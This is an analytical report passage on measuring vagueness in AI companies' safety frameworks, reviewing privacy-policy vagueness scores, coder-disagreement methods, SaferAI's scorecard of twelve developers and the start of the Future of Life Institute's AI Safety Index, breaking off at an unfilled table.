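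The researchers report that they reached saturation after five policies, meaning that further reading turned up nothing new. This is a good sign that the list is nearly complete for privacy policies, but it doesn't show that three people working separately would have built the same list. Their July 2016 draft gives no figure for agreement between them, and neither does the abstract of the companion paper on the taxonomy and the survey behind the weights (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016, *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*). An agreement figure would help most for the choice of words, because deciding which words belong on the list is harder than sorting them into categories, such as putting "may" under modality.

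### From comparisons to weights

The researchers used a paired-comparison survey to give vague terms different weights, because a simple count would treat "may" and "generally" as equally vague. This kind of survey shows people two statements at a time and asks them to choose between them. It avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 6 out of 10 may be another person's 8. In an example from the project's slides, *usable privacy policies* (2017), respondents had to pick the "more clear description" of how the company treats personal information from "We share your personal information as needed" and "We generally may share some of your personal information."

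The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a number for each statement. If statement *i* has the coefficient β*ᵢ* and statement *j* has β*ⱼ*, then:

P(*i* seems vaguer than *j*) = exp(β*ᵢ*) / (exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*))

Two statements with the same coefficient each have a 50% chance of seeming vaguer. If the coefficients differ by 1, the statement with the higher coefficient has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Software finds the coefficients that make the respondents' choices most probable. Adding 10 to every coefficient would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researcher has to fix one coefficient, usually at zero.

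The four categories can form 15 combinations, and the researchers estimated a coefficient for each. The table gives eight of them, with illustrative wording.

| Terms in the statement | Illustration | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, quantifier | "We collect some data as needed" | 1.619 |
| Condition | "We collect data as needed" | 1.783 |
| Condition, modal | "We may collect data as needed" | 1.864 |
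| Quantifier | "We collect some data" | 2.710 |
| Modal | "We may collect data" | 2.865 |
| All four | "We may generally collect some data as needed" | 2.899 |
| Generalisation | "We generally collect data" | 3.550 |
| Generalisation, modal | "We may generally collect data" | 4.045 |

On these figures, a respondent comparing "may generally collect" with "may collect" would find the first vaguer about 76% of the time.

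Conditions made statements seem clearer, although the researchers had expected every extra vague term to make a statement vaguer, up to some limit. A statement with all four kinds of term scored about the same as one with only "may". The researchers suggest that "as necessary" makes collection sound exceptional, whereas "generally" makes it sound routine. That is a plausible account of how people read these phrases, but the phrase "as necessary" would give an outsider very little help in proving that a company had collected more than was necessary. The survey measured how clear a statement seems, not whether anyone could tell that a company had broken it.

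In a separate survey using short scenarios, Bhatia and colleagues found that people were less willing to share personal information when a privacy policy's wording was vaguer.

Reidenberg and colleagues also describe statements with a generalisation and a modal term as "twice as vague" as those with a condition and a modal term, apparently because 4.045 is about twice 1.864. This ratio depends on which statement has the coefficient zero. That is probably a plain statement without vague terms, though they don't say so in the draft. Even then, the model supports only the claim that people would find the first kind vaguer about 90% of the time.

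The separate comparisons of terms within a category show the problem more clearly. There, "as appropriate" has a coefficient of 0.70 and "as necessary" has 0.01. The difference between the coefficients means that about two out of three respondents would find "as appropriate" vaguer, but their ratio doesn't mean that it is 70 times as vague.

### Calculating a policy's score

The coding unit is the action-information pair, which combines one of four practices (collecting, retaining, sharing or using) with one type of information. "We may collect your name and address" contains two pairs. The researchers identified the pairs with a technique from earlier work. People built the taxonomy, but language-processing software scored the policies.

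Each pair with vague wording gets the coefficient for its combination of categories, and every other pair gets zero. The score is the total divided by the number of pairs:

*V* = (sum of the coefficients) / (number of action-information pairs)

Suppose a short policy contains five statements with one pair each.

| Statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| We collect your email address. | 0 |
| We use your phone number to arrange deliveries. | 0 |
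| We may share your location with advertisers. | 2.865 |
| We may generally share your purchase history. | 4.045 |
| We may keep your address as needed. | 1.864 |

The weights add up to 8.774, so the score is 8.774/5, or 1.75.

Dividing by the number of pairs keeps long policies from scoring as vague just because they are long. Overstock's policy has 24 vague terms, the fewest of the 15, and scores 1.71, while Verizon's has 135 and scores 1.38. But the division also lets a company lower its score without removing any vague statements. If the company in the example added five plain statements about other data, its score would halve to 0.88.

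A company could also exploit the weight for conditions. Adding "as needed" to the statement about location would lower its weight from 2.865 to 1.864 and the policy's score to 1.55, although the company would have promised almost nothing more. Replacing that statement with "We sell your location to advertisers" would lower the score further, to 1.18, because the new wording contains no term on the list. Reidenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure how well a policy protects privacy.

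The score also ignores differences within a category. "Likely" and "possibly" are both modal terms, so they count the same, though the survey suggests that people would find "possibly" vaguer about 89% of the time. In *VASH*, which presents a more recent method for scoring privacy policies, Zhou, Yu and colleagues write that existing methods often miss such fine distinctions.

### The results, and a row of misplaced means

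The researchers added the policies of five large banks to test the effect of regulation. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires American banks to tell customers about their privacy practices, and banks can comply by using a model form whose wording eight federal agencies approved. All five banks had based their policies on this form.

Five of the original 15 companies belonged to the US–EU Safe Harbor, an arrangement for transferring European data that the EU's top court struck down in 2015. Safe Harbor required companies to describe certain practices but gave them no model wording. The other ten had no such specific duty.

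| Group | Policies | Lowest and highest scores | Mean in the draft | Mean of the listed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks using the model form | 5 | 0.35–0.96 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Safe Harbor members | 5 | 0.79–2.07 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Unregulated companies | 10 | 1.02–2.09 | 1.36 | 1.47 |

The two means for the unregulated companies differ because the row of means in the draft seems to have shifted by one column. The row lists 1.36, 1.34, 1.60, 1.45 and 1.47 under the headings for the total, collection, retention, sharing and use. The individual scores give the same numbers for collection, retention, sharing, use and the total, in that order, so 1.36 is the mean for collection.

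The mistake also affects the draft's comparison of the three groups. It doesn't undermine the main finding, because the correct mean slightly widens the gap between banks and unregulated companies. But according to a footnote in the draft, unregulated policies are less vague about sharing than Safe Harbor policies. The listed scores show the opposite, averaging 1.60 for unregulated policies and 1.38 for Safe Harbor policies. It would be safer to check these means against the version in the *Journal of Legal Studies* before quoting them.

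### Whether regulation made the policies clearer

Every bank scores below every unregulated company. There are 3,003 ways to choose five policies out of 15, so if the groups didn't really differ, the probability that the banks would have the five lowest scores is 1 in 3,003. The two-sided p-value of this exact test is about 0.0007.

That figure assumes the policies are independent, but the banks' policies aren't, because they all come from one template. If the template is counted as a single text with the lowest of 11 scores, the p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. This may be too severe, as the banks' scores vary from 0.35 to 0.96, but most of the evidence is still about one form. The study gives good reason to think this form is clearer than ten ordinary privacy policies, and much less reason to think regulation generally makes companies write clearly. Banks may also differ from shops and telecommunications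 companies in other ways that affect their policies.

Reidenberg and colleagues also draw the narrower conclusion that model wording works better than a list of topics to cover. The Safe Harbor scores are consistent with this conclusion, since they overlap heavily with the unregulated companies' scores and the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.16. Companies also chose whether to join Safe Harbor, so even a clear difference might only have shown that the companies that joined were already more open.

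Evidence from a later California law supports the same conclusion. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 tells businesses what to disclose. In *Fighting the Fog*, Chen, Fang and colleagues examined how 95 of the most popular websites in the United States responded. Many said they did not "sell" personal information, while others with apparently similar practices admitted their sharing might count as a sale. In a survey of 364 Californians, such differences affected how well people understood the policies. Chen and colleagues blame the law's vague terms as well as possible non-compliance. California's AI law likewise requires a framework without supplying model wording, so it is closer to these rules than to the banks' form.

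The researchers counted omissions separately from vagueness, giving each policy one point for every practice it didn't mention. Citigroup and PNC each got a point for not saying how long they keep data, but these points didn't affect their vagueness scores, and PNC's score of 0.35 is the lowest of all 20. Bank of America discussed retention vaguely and scored 2.87 on that practice. Deleting the passage would have lowered its overall score.

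Each score has a standard error, such as 0.06 for Costco's 1.02 and 0.11 for Time Warner's 2.09. The draft doesn't explain how the researchers calculated these errors, but there is a clue in the scores of two of the banks. Bank of America and Capital One both score 2.87 on retention, with a standard error of 0.15. These figures match, after rounding, the coefficient for a modal term alone (2.865) and its standard error (0.147).

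The standard errors therefore seem to cover only the survey's uncertainty about the weights. They leave out mistakes in finding the pairs or the vague terms, and the choice of companies. JP Morgan, for example, scores 0 on use with a standard error of 0, even though the software could have missed something. The policies also share any errors in the weights, since all are scored with the same ones. If the modal weight were too low, nearly all the scores would be too low, and the ranking might hardly change. It would be wrong to compare two policies as though their standard errors were independent.

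### When expert readers disagree

Besides using word lists, researchers can detect vagueness by checking whether well-informed people interpret the same policy differently. If they do, the policy may be at fault. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, by Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues, compared how experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary users interpreted privacy policies. It concluded that the differences between their interpretations may mean that policies mislead the public.

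Experts also disagree with each other. When a bankrupt company wants to sell its customers' data, a court may appoint an expert to consider whether its privacy policy allows the sale. Bradley studied these experts' filings in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* and found that the experts disagreed about the meaning of even fairly standard provisions. They were independent and had a specific question to answer, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

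Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, built a dataset around this idea. Two law students independently answered 64 multiple-choice questions about each of 149 companies' privacy policies, including any documents that formed part of the policy. The students could answer that a policy did not address a question, and they recorded how confident they were. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein kept the students' disagreements in the final data because, in their view, a legal text can have more than one reasonable reading. Most researchers would have tried to remove the disagreements.

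This works only if the disagreements come from the policies rather than the coding scheme. For ten weeks, the researchers met the coders weekly and sorted each disagreement or doubtful answer into one of five causes:

- The question was confusing.
- The possible answers didn't fit the text or the law.
- The answers overlooked a legal rule that applies when a contract is silent.
- A coder had made a mistake.
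- The policy itself was unclear.

They rewrote questions and answers to deal with the first three causes, had coders answer the revised questions, and corrected mistakes. They left disagreements about unclear text alone. After five rounds of revision, they stopped finding problems with the questions and answers.

The coders agreed on 79% of answers. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.96. Researchers who follow the usual cut-offs would discard data with an average that low, but Marotta-Wurgler and Stein regard much of the disagreement as a finding about the policies. As evidence, they report that coders agreed less often when they were less confident, and that most of the disagreement came from seven questions. But both patterns would also appear if those questions were simply hard to answer.

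The weakest step is deciding why two coders disagreed. The researchers decided this themselves, even though they had designed the coding scheme. A team with a poor codebook could use the same argument to excuse its low reliability. All but one of the coders had also studied consumer contracts with the same two professors at one law school, and the researchers acknowledge that this shared training could have hidden remaining problems in the scheme.

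Two coders are also too few to show whether a particular passage is vague. Suppose 20% of commitments are so unclear that coders choose between two answers at random, and each coder independently makes a mistake on 10% of the rest. Two coders will disagree on half of the unclear commitments and 18% of the clear ones. Clear commitments are four times as common, so only about 41% of the disputed commitments will be unclear. With five coders, a researcher could count only three-to-two splits as disputed, and about 66% of those would be unclear.

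Researchers can reasonably treat disagreement between coders as a measure of vagueness if they have enough coders, ask them whether specific conduct would break a promise, and use a codebook that outsiders have tested. Otherwise, it is safer to attribute the disagreement to coder error.

### Adapting the score to safety frameworks

Reidenberg and colleagues expect their method to work for other consumer documents if researchers update the list of terms, mark the relevant actions and decide which topics to score separately. They think a handful of documents would be enough for the update, because they reached saturation quickly. The method needs larger changes for safety frameworks, partly because AI developers use different vague words.

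OpenAI's promise to wait until risks are "sufficiently minimized" contains no term on the privacy list, so it would score 0, the same as a precise commitment. The list treats "appropriate" as a condition, so Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" would probably get one of the lowest weights. But Amazon uses the word to describe how good the safeguards must be, not when the promise applies. The taxonomy needs a fifth category for vague standards, with words such as "sufficient", "material" and "appropriate".

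The coding unit would also have to change from the action-information pair to the commitment. This would keep a strength of the method, since it would still ignore vague words outside the relevant statements, such as those in Google DeepMind's remark that models "may pose heightened risk". Because commitments vary more than statements about data, a researcher should score topics such as outside review and pausing separately and report, beside the scores, any topic a framework doesn't address.

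Finally, the weights would need a new survey, because comparisons of statements about personal information don't show how vague "sufficiently minimized" is. The researcher should also ask respondents which statement would make it easier to tell whether the developer had kept its promise, instead of which is clearer. That wording might well give conditions such as "as appropriate" a high weight instead of a low one. The respondents should know enough about AI evaluations to imagine how a developer could break its promise.

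A fifth category would make the survey larger. Four categories produce 16 kinds of statement, including the plain one, and 120 possible pairs, while five produce 32 kinds and 496 pairs. No respondent has to see every pair, but the researcher needs enough answers to connect every kind of statement with the others. For a dozen frameworks, it may take less work to skip the weights, have several coders judge a few realistic cases for each commitment, and publish how often they disagreed.

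## Scorecards in which analysts apply a checklist

Counting vague terms shows how a developer worded its commitments but not which commitments it left out. To make a scorecard, analysts list what a framework should contain and grade each developer on every item. The most detailed scorecard for safety frameworks is SaferAI's, in which Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve developers on 65 criteria.

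### Criteria, weights and levels

The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues describe them as an aspirational benchmark, so a low score may partly reflect how young the field is. The four equally weighted dimensions cover different parts of the work:

- Risk identification covers how a developer finds and describes possible harms, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
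- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept and which measurements would show that a model is close to that limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model and filters against misuse, and checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what the developer tells the public.

Each criterion has a short checklist, and the score has seven possible levels.

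| Score | What it means, in short |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the matter |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with evidence of partial implementation |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps and apparently thorough implementation |
| 90% | Excellent detail and apparently complete, mature implementation |
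| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The levels are closer together at the ends because the researchers wanted to separate a bare mention from no mention. In the middle, moving up one level adds 25 points. Only 15 of the 780 scores are 90%, and only one is 100%, which Anthropic received for stating how often it evaluates its models.

The upper levels refer to implementation, but the researchers read only the frameworks, so they could see whether a developer described a practice in detail but not whether anyone carried it out. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nonetheless described 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. For a study of vagueness, it would be better to rewrite these levels to refer only to the text.

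### One criterion, scored for Meta and Google DeepMind

Under criterion 2.1.1.1, analysts check whether a developer has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The developer must set this out "clearly and explicitly" for each risk domain, though a description in words is enough. For example, it could name a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario that it would not allow.

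Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve. Its framework lists six "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", three involving cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale fraud. The researchers treated the list as an implicit risk tolerance. They noted that Meta could have explained what counts as widespread damage, and recommended stating a probability and a severity for each domain.

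Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it, and promises to reduce risks to an "acceptable" or "appropriate" level. The researchers accepted that the capability thresholds imply some tolerance for risk, but found the wording vague and discretionary. Google DeepMind also sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because its thresholds for that risk are "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

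Google DeepMind's low score is easy to defend, because an outsider who knew everything about one of its models still couldn't say whether the remaining risk was "acceptable" in the company's sense. Meta's high score is harder to defend, because the checklist asks for an explicit tolerance and the researchers themselves call Meta's implicit.

| Developer | Score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
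| Meta | 75% | Six described outcomes, covering both of its risk domains |
| OpenAI | 50% | Described scenarios, and a definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 50% | For misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage; nothing for loss of control |
| Amazon | 25% | A tolerance implied by its capability thresholds |
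| Google DeepMind | 10% | "Severe harm", undefined |

xAI gives numbers and Meta doesn't, yet Meta scores 25 points more. The criterion rewards a developer for covering all its domains, and xAI left one out. That is a reasonable thing to reward, but it means that the score doesn't rank these five passages by how vague they are. An outsider would find it easier to recognise one hundred deaths than "widespread" damage.

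Amazon's score of 25% is also debatable. One of the company's thresholds describes a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". One of Meta's outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. The scores may differ because Amazon describes what a model could do, while Meta describes what would happen in the world. But the two passages are about equally specific, and another careful scorer could have given both developers 50%.

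Such choices can affect the ranking. This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the overall score. It is a third of the score for defining a tolerance, which is 80% of the score for setting a tolerance, which is 35% of the dimension, which is 25% of the total. Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion is therefore worth about 1.5 points overall. Meta finished with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%, so Meta would probably have ranked below Google DeepMind if the researchers had given both companies the same score here.

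### Two scorers and two reviewers

One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers. The team repeated this until, in its words, "disagreements were minimal".

The methodology doesn't define "minimal" or report Krippendorff's alpha, percent agreement or any other measure of reliability. The team couldn't have calculated a meaningful one, because no two people scored the same pair independently. The reviewers saw a score and its justification before forming their own view. A reviewer who would have chosen 50% working alone may well accept a colleague's 25% if the written reasons are sensible, so the number of objections would understate how much independent scorers differ. As with consensus coding, the final scores don't show where the first readings differed.

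The process does help in comparing developers, because the same person gave all twelve their first scores on a given criterion, so a strict scorer was strict with all of them.

Random errors would partly cancel out across 65 criteria. If the errors are independent, the typical error in a developer's overall score is:

σ × √(Σ*w*²)

where σ is the typical error on one criterion and *w* is each criterion's share of the total. With SaferAI's weights, the square root is about 0.15. Suppose a quarter of the scores are wrong by 20 points, some too high and some too low. Then σ is 10 points, the typical error in an overall score is about 1.5 points, and the typical error in the difference between two developers is about 2. Anthropic's ten-point lead over G42 would easily survive errors of this size. The order of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, which finished within about three points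 of each other, might not.

Nobody knows whether a quarter is the right figure, but a second, independent set of scores could test it. Scoring all 780 pairs at five minutes each would take 65 hours. A second scoring of a random fifth of the criteria would cover 156 pairs and give a rough estimate.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities published the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. The index measures how much developers disclose about their models, rather than what they promise about severe risks. Two researchers independently marked ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 marks. They then settled their disagreements and let the developers contest the results. For the 2024 edition, developers supplied the information before the researchers scored it.

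The average developer earned 37 of the 100 points in that first edition. If both researchers awarded points at about that rate, chance agreement would have been about 53% and Cohen's kappa about 0.68. That is decent but not very high agreement, given that the researchers only had to choose between yes and no. SaferAI's seven levels require finer judgements, so independent scorers would probably give identical scores less often, though many of their disagreements would be by a single level.

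Letting developers respond to their scores is useful because they know their own documents and are motivated to find passages the scorers missed. But they have no reason to report errors that raised their scores, so their corrections tend to push scores up. Scorers can reduce this bias by asking for a page reference with each objection and then rechecking the same criterion for every developer.

### What readers can check

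Unlike most scorecards, SaferAI's comes with over 100,000 words of published reasoning. It gives the quoted passage, the argument and a suggestion for improvement for nearly every score. The researchers also stated when they found no relevant quotes, so a reader can refute a score of 0% by finding one.

This openness lets readers catch mistakes. Amazon scored 25% for covering the main risks in the literature. According to the rationale, Amazon covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research but leaves out, among other things, nuclear and radiological risks, which CBRN already includes. Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion, although it covers much the same three domains according to METR's list above. The researchers may have had other reasons for the gap, since the checklist also gives credit for citing literature and for breaking down loss-of-control risks. If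 Amazon had also scored 50%, its total would have risen by 1.25 points, enough to break its tie with Microsoft.

Some subtotals in the table of results also don't match the scores they are based on. One row of subtotals combines three criteria on risk indicators, the measurable signs that a model needs stronger safeguards. Naver scored 10%, 0% and 0% on these, so its weighted average can't be higher than 10%, but the table gives 15%. NVIDIA and Cohere have similar discrepancies, and several other subtotals in that row don't follow from the listed weights. Recalculating the row would change any developer's total by only about half a point, but the 65 individual scores are safer to reuse than the subtotals.

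No one would have found either problem if SaferAI had published only a league table, even one with a coefficient. Publishing both the rationales and a coefficient would be best, because readers could use the rationales to check individual scores and the coefficient to estimate how many other scores are likely to be in doubt.

### The results and the composite score

The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, and no developer reaches 50% in any dimension. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring developer on every criterion.

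| Dimension | Median | Best single developer | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

An earlier version of the paper gave the overall composite as 52%. The current version gives 51% in the abstract and executive summary but 54% in the main text and appendix. The gap between 51% and 54% can be explained by an error in the executive summary, which lists OpenAI's own risk analysis score, 28%, as the composite for that dimension. Averaging 47%, 28%, 54% and 75% gives 51%, and replacing 28% with the correct 39% gives 54%. So 54% is the figure that fits the researchers' definition, and the difference from 51% doesn't mean that any framework, score or weight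 changed.

Stelling and colleagues read the composite as a sign that developers could do much better by borrowing from each other. They are probably right, but 54% may somewhat overestimate what the best existing texts contain. If some scores are too generous and others too harsh, taking the highest of twelve will tend to favor the generous ones. The imaginary company would also have to combine commitments from very different businesses. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a developer outside the five that the researchers consider the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers point out that a company with less advanced models may find it easier to publish an ambitious promise, because it is less likely to have to act on it soon.

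The composite score differs most between governance and risk analysis. Banking and nuclear power have had boards, risk committees and auditors for decades, so AI developers can copy them. But there is no established method for deciding how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, or for proving that a safeguard keeps risk below that level. The researchers therefore suggest that the low governance scores mainly reflect a failure to adopt known practices, while the low risk analysis scores may also reflect missing knowledge.

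SaferAI's scores are harder to compare over time because it changed its method between the October 2024 and July 2025 ratings. In 2024 it graded developers on a scale from 0 to 5, didn't cover governance, and read everything they had published, including research papers and reports on individual models. In 2025 it read only the frameworks. When the 2025 ratings came out, Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in 2024. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, so the narrower scope could have lowered its position even if its practices hadn't changed.

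Google DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work. The objection is fair if readers take the score as a verdict on the company. Stelling and colleagues defend the narrower scope by arguing that a paper may describe a single experiment, whereas a framework is a continuing commitment, and that counting everything favours companies that publish a lot. Their choice is clearly better for a study of how vague the frameworks are, because a research paper on testing safeguards doesn't make a phrase like "an acceptable level" in a framework any more precise.

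### Whether a low score means vague wording

The most common score in SaferAI's table is 0%, which makes up 331 of the 780 scores (42%). Most of these zeros mean that a developer's framework does not address the criterion. For example, every developer scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The codebook described earlier would code these omissions separately from vagueness, but SaferAI includes them in its averages.

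Scoring missing subjects as zero has a large effect on the ranking. Anthropic has 12 zeros and OpenAI 15, while Cohere has 38 and Naver 42. Anthropic's unweighted average across all 65 criteria is about 35%, and Naver's is about 9%. Leaving out the zeros changes the averages to 42% and 25%. Anthropic still does better where both companies wrote something, but much of its lead comes from covering more subjects. Naver's framework is short, so its low average partly reflects length rather than vagueness.

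A score of zero doesn't always mean that a framework omits the topic. Meta scored 0% for numerical risk thresholds, though it discusses them in its framework and explains that current evaluations don't allow "a fixed set of quantitative metrics". That explanation is more informative than an omission, but the score doesn't reflect the difference.

Scores above zero can also have different causes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all scored 50% on criterion 2.2.4, which covers whether a developer will stop work if it can't make a model safe enough. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" at its highest threshold but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promises to pause the training of more capable models, but its wording on models already deployed is weaker. Meta says it will stop, but only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so its commitment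 depends on what other tools exist. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

OpenAI's main fault here is that it leaves something out, Meta's is that it sets a narrow condition, and xAI's is that it gives itself discretion. Someone who saw only the four identical scores would assume that the promises were about equally good. The researchers say that phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments, but they set no fixed deduction, so nobody can subtract the effect of discretion afterwards. In the element scheme, a coder would record xAI's "may" under the escape question and Meta's condition under the trigger.

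SaferAI also takes marks off for policies that are clear. OpenAI says it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. SaferAI lowered OpenAI's score on one criterion for this clause because its researchers think a developer should judge its safeguards against a fixed limit, not against its competitors. That is a reasonable view about safety, but an outsider can understand the clause well enough, and OpenAI would have scored higher on that criterion without it.

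The scores for outside audits raise a similar question. Anthropic scored 75% for the roughly yearly review described earlier, which covers only procedural compliance. G42 scored 90% for annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework" and a promise to seek outside advice on its assessments. G42's audits also seem to be about compliance, so they may be no broader than Anthropic's reviews. Anthropic stated this limit and lost marks for it. G42's firm annual deadline deserves some credit, but a scoring system shouldn't give developers a reason to leave an audit's scope unstated.

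Loose wording can also score highly. Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or when performance has increased sixfold. The three-month deadline is precise, but the English summary quoted earlier doesn't say how a sixfold increase would be measured.

On some criteria, however, the score does follow vagueness closely. OpenAI scored 10% on whether it defines how secure a model must be at each capability level. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the researchers objected that the whole purpose of such a threshold is to define "sufficient". Google DeepMind scored 75% on the same criterion because it ties its thresholds for misuse to security levels published by the research organisation RAND. An outside expert could look up these levels and judge whether the company had met them. The criteria on thresholds would be a good starting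 point for a rough measure of vagueness from SaferAI's existing data.

A more careful study could reuse the quotations instead of the scores. Nearly all of the 449 pairs with nonzero scores include a passage that coders could grade for its actor, action, trigger, threshold, deadline and escape clause. This would give the coders most of the relevant text, but they would first need to remove duplicates, because some passages appear under several criteria. They would also need to search the frameworks for commitments that match none of the 65 criteria.

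### Promises, practice and SaferAI's work for G42

Stelling and colleagues list three limitations of their work. The first is that a framework may not match what a company does. A developer will score well for detailed promises even if it ignores them, and badly for a brief document even if its internal procedures are careful. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's capabilities and risks.

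In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept eight promises made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, compared with the 33% that SaferAI gave OpenAI's safety framework. The two scores don't conflict because they measure different things. The more loosely a promise is worded, the less evidence a company needs to show that it acted on it, so a score for keeping commitments is hard to interpret without some measure of how vague the commitments were.

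The second limitation is that SaferAI checked only whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. A developer can earn marks for a precise threshold that is set far too high, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise. This matters less for a study of vagueness, because a precise but inadequate promise should still count as precise.

Third, scoring takes judgement. The researchers accept that the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" isn't always sharp, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage satisfies a checklist. They see the published reasoning as the main safeguard. It lets readers challenge any individual score, but readers have to work out for themselves how many scores are open to challenge.

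The researchers also disclose, in footnotes, that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 came third and has five scores of 90%, more than any other developer. Favouritism is one possible explanation. A more innocent one is that SaferAI told G42 what it considers good practice and G42 wrote it down. In that case the high scores are accurate, but they reflect G42's access to SaferAI more than its own thinking. Readers can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

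SaferAI deserves credit for the disclosure. Excluding G42 leaves the median at 18% and lowers the composite only from 54% to about 52%, so the doubt is mainly about G42's own rank, not the general findings. A scorer outside SaferAI could have checked that rank.

### The dispute over penalising flexible wording

By giving lower scores to discretionary language, SaferAI takes a position on what frameworks are for, and many people in the industry would dispute it. Developers are writing about capabilities that don't exist yet and safeguards that nobody has tested. If a company promises a specific safeguard today and it turns out to be useless, the company must either waste effort on keeping the promise or break it in public. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's post on version 3 of Anthropic's policy for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk.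 They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The reply is that a promise compatible with any decision gives outsiders nothing to check. If Google DeepMind releases a model and says the risk was "acceptable", critics can disagree with the decision, but they can't show that the company broke its framework. They also can't object in advance, because they don't know what the company will regard as acceptable until it has decided. California's penalties have little effect if a framework is almost impossible to violate.

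Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn and one that lets others hold it to account. They conclude that current texts suit the first purpose better, but don't say which side is right. Their scoring is less neutral, because a developer loses marks for writing its framework as a working document. They soften this penalty a little by letting developers earn full marks on some criteria through strong outside checks, since audits can provide accountability without detailed public promises.

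Uncertainty is a convincing reason for vague wording in some commitments and a weak one in others. Nobody can yet say with confidence which safeguards would control a model that tries to deceive its developers, so a company that admits this is being honest. But a company can already name the committee that approves a release or set a date for an audit. Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", for example, when it could name them. If uncertainty were the main reason for vague wording, developers should score much better on governance than on risk analysis, but the medians are 20% and 17%. The composite of 75% does show that at least some developers have been specific about governance.

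That comparison isn't decisive, because the medians reflect silence as well as vague wording, and a company may have legal or commercial reasons to keep its governance flexible. Still, it suggests that a scorecard should treat the two kinds of commitment differently. Where the science is unsettled, scorers could accept an open choice of safeguards if the developer commits to a set procedure for making it. For example, Anthropic's policy requires the company to specify in advance, for models that need its stronger safeguards, what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted range of risk. Anthropic still chooses the evidence, but an outsider with access to its records could check whether it wrote anything down before releasing the model.

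## Expert panels, and why scorecards rank developers differently

SaferAI combines 65 scores into one number using public weights. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, staff compile evidence on each company, and a panel of seven experts reads it, decides how to weigh it, and awards letter grades.

### How the Index grades a framework

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

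The Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They arranged it in grading sheets, with a column for each company and rows for topics such as risk tolerance. The experts, who include machine-learning professors and governance specialists, grade only the domains closest to their field. They can give any grade from A+ to F, may add reasons, and decide how much each indicator counts. The Institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

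The staff's summaries contain some judgements. In the entry on Google DeepMind's risk tolerance, for example, staff note that the framework only "implicitly" distinguishes severe harm from significant harm and doesn't describe either in detail. An expert who reads this entry before the framework already knows that staff found the wording vague. The sheets link to the original documents, but outsiders can't tell how closely each expert read them.

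| Company | Safety Frameworks grade | Some of the reviewers' reasons |
|---|---|---|
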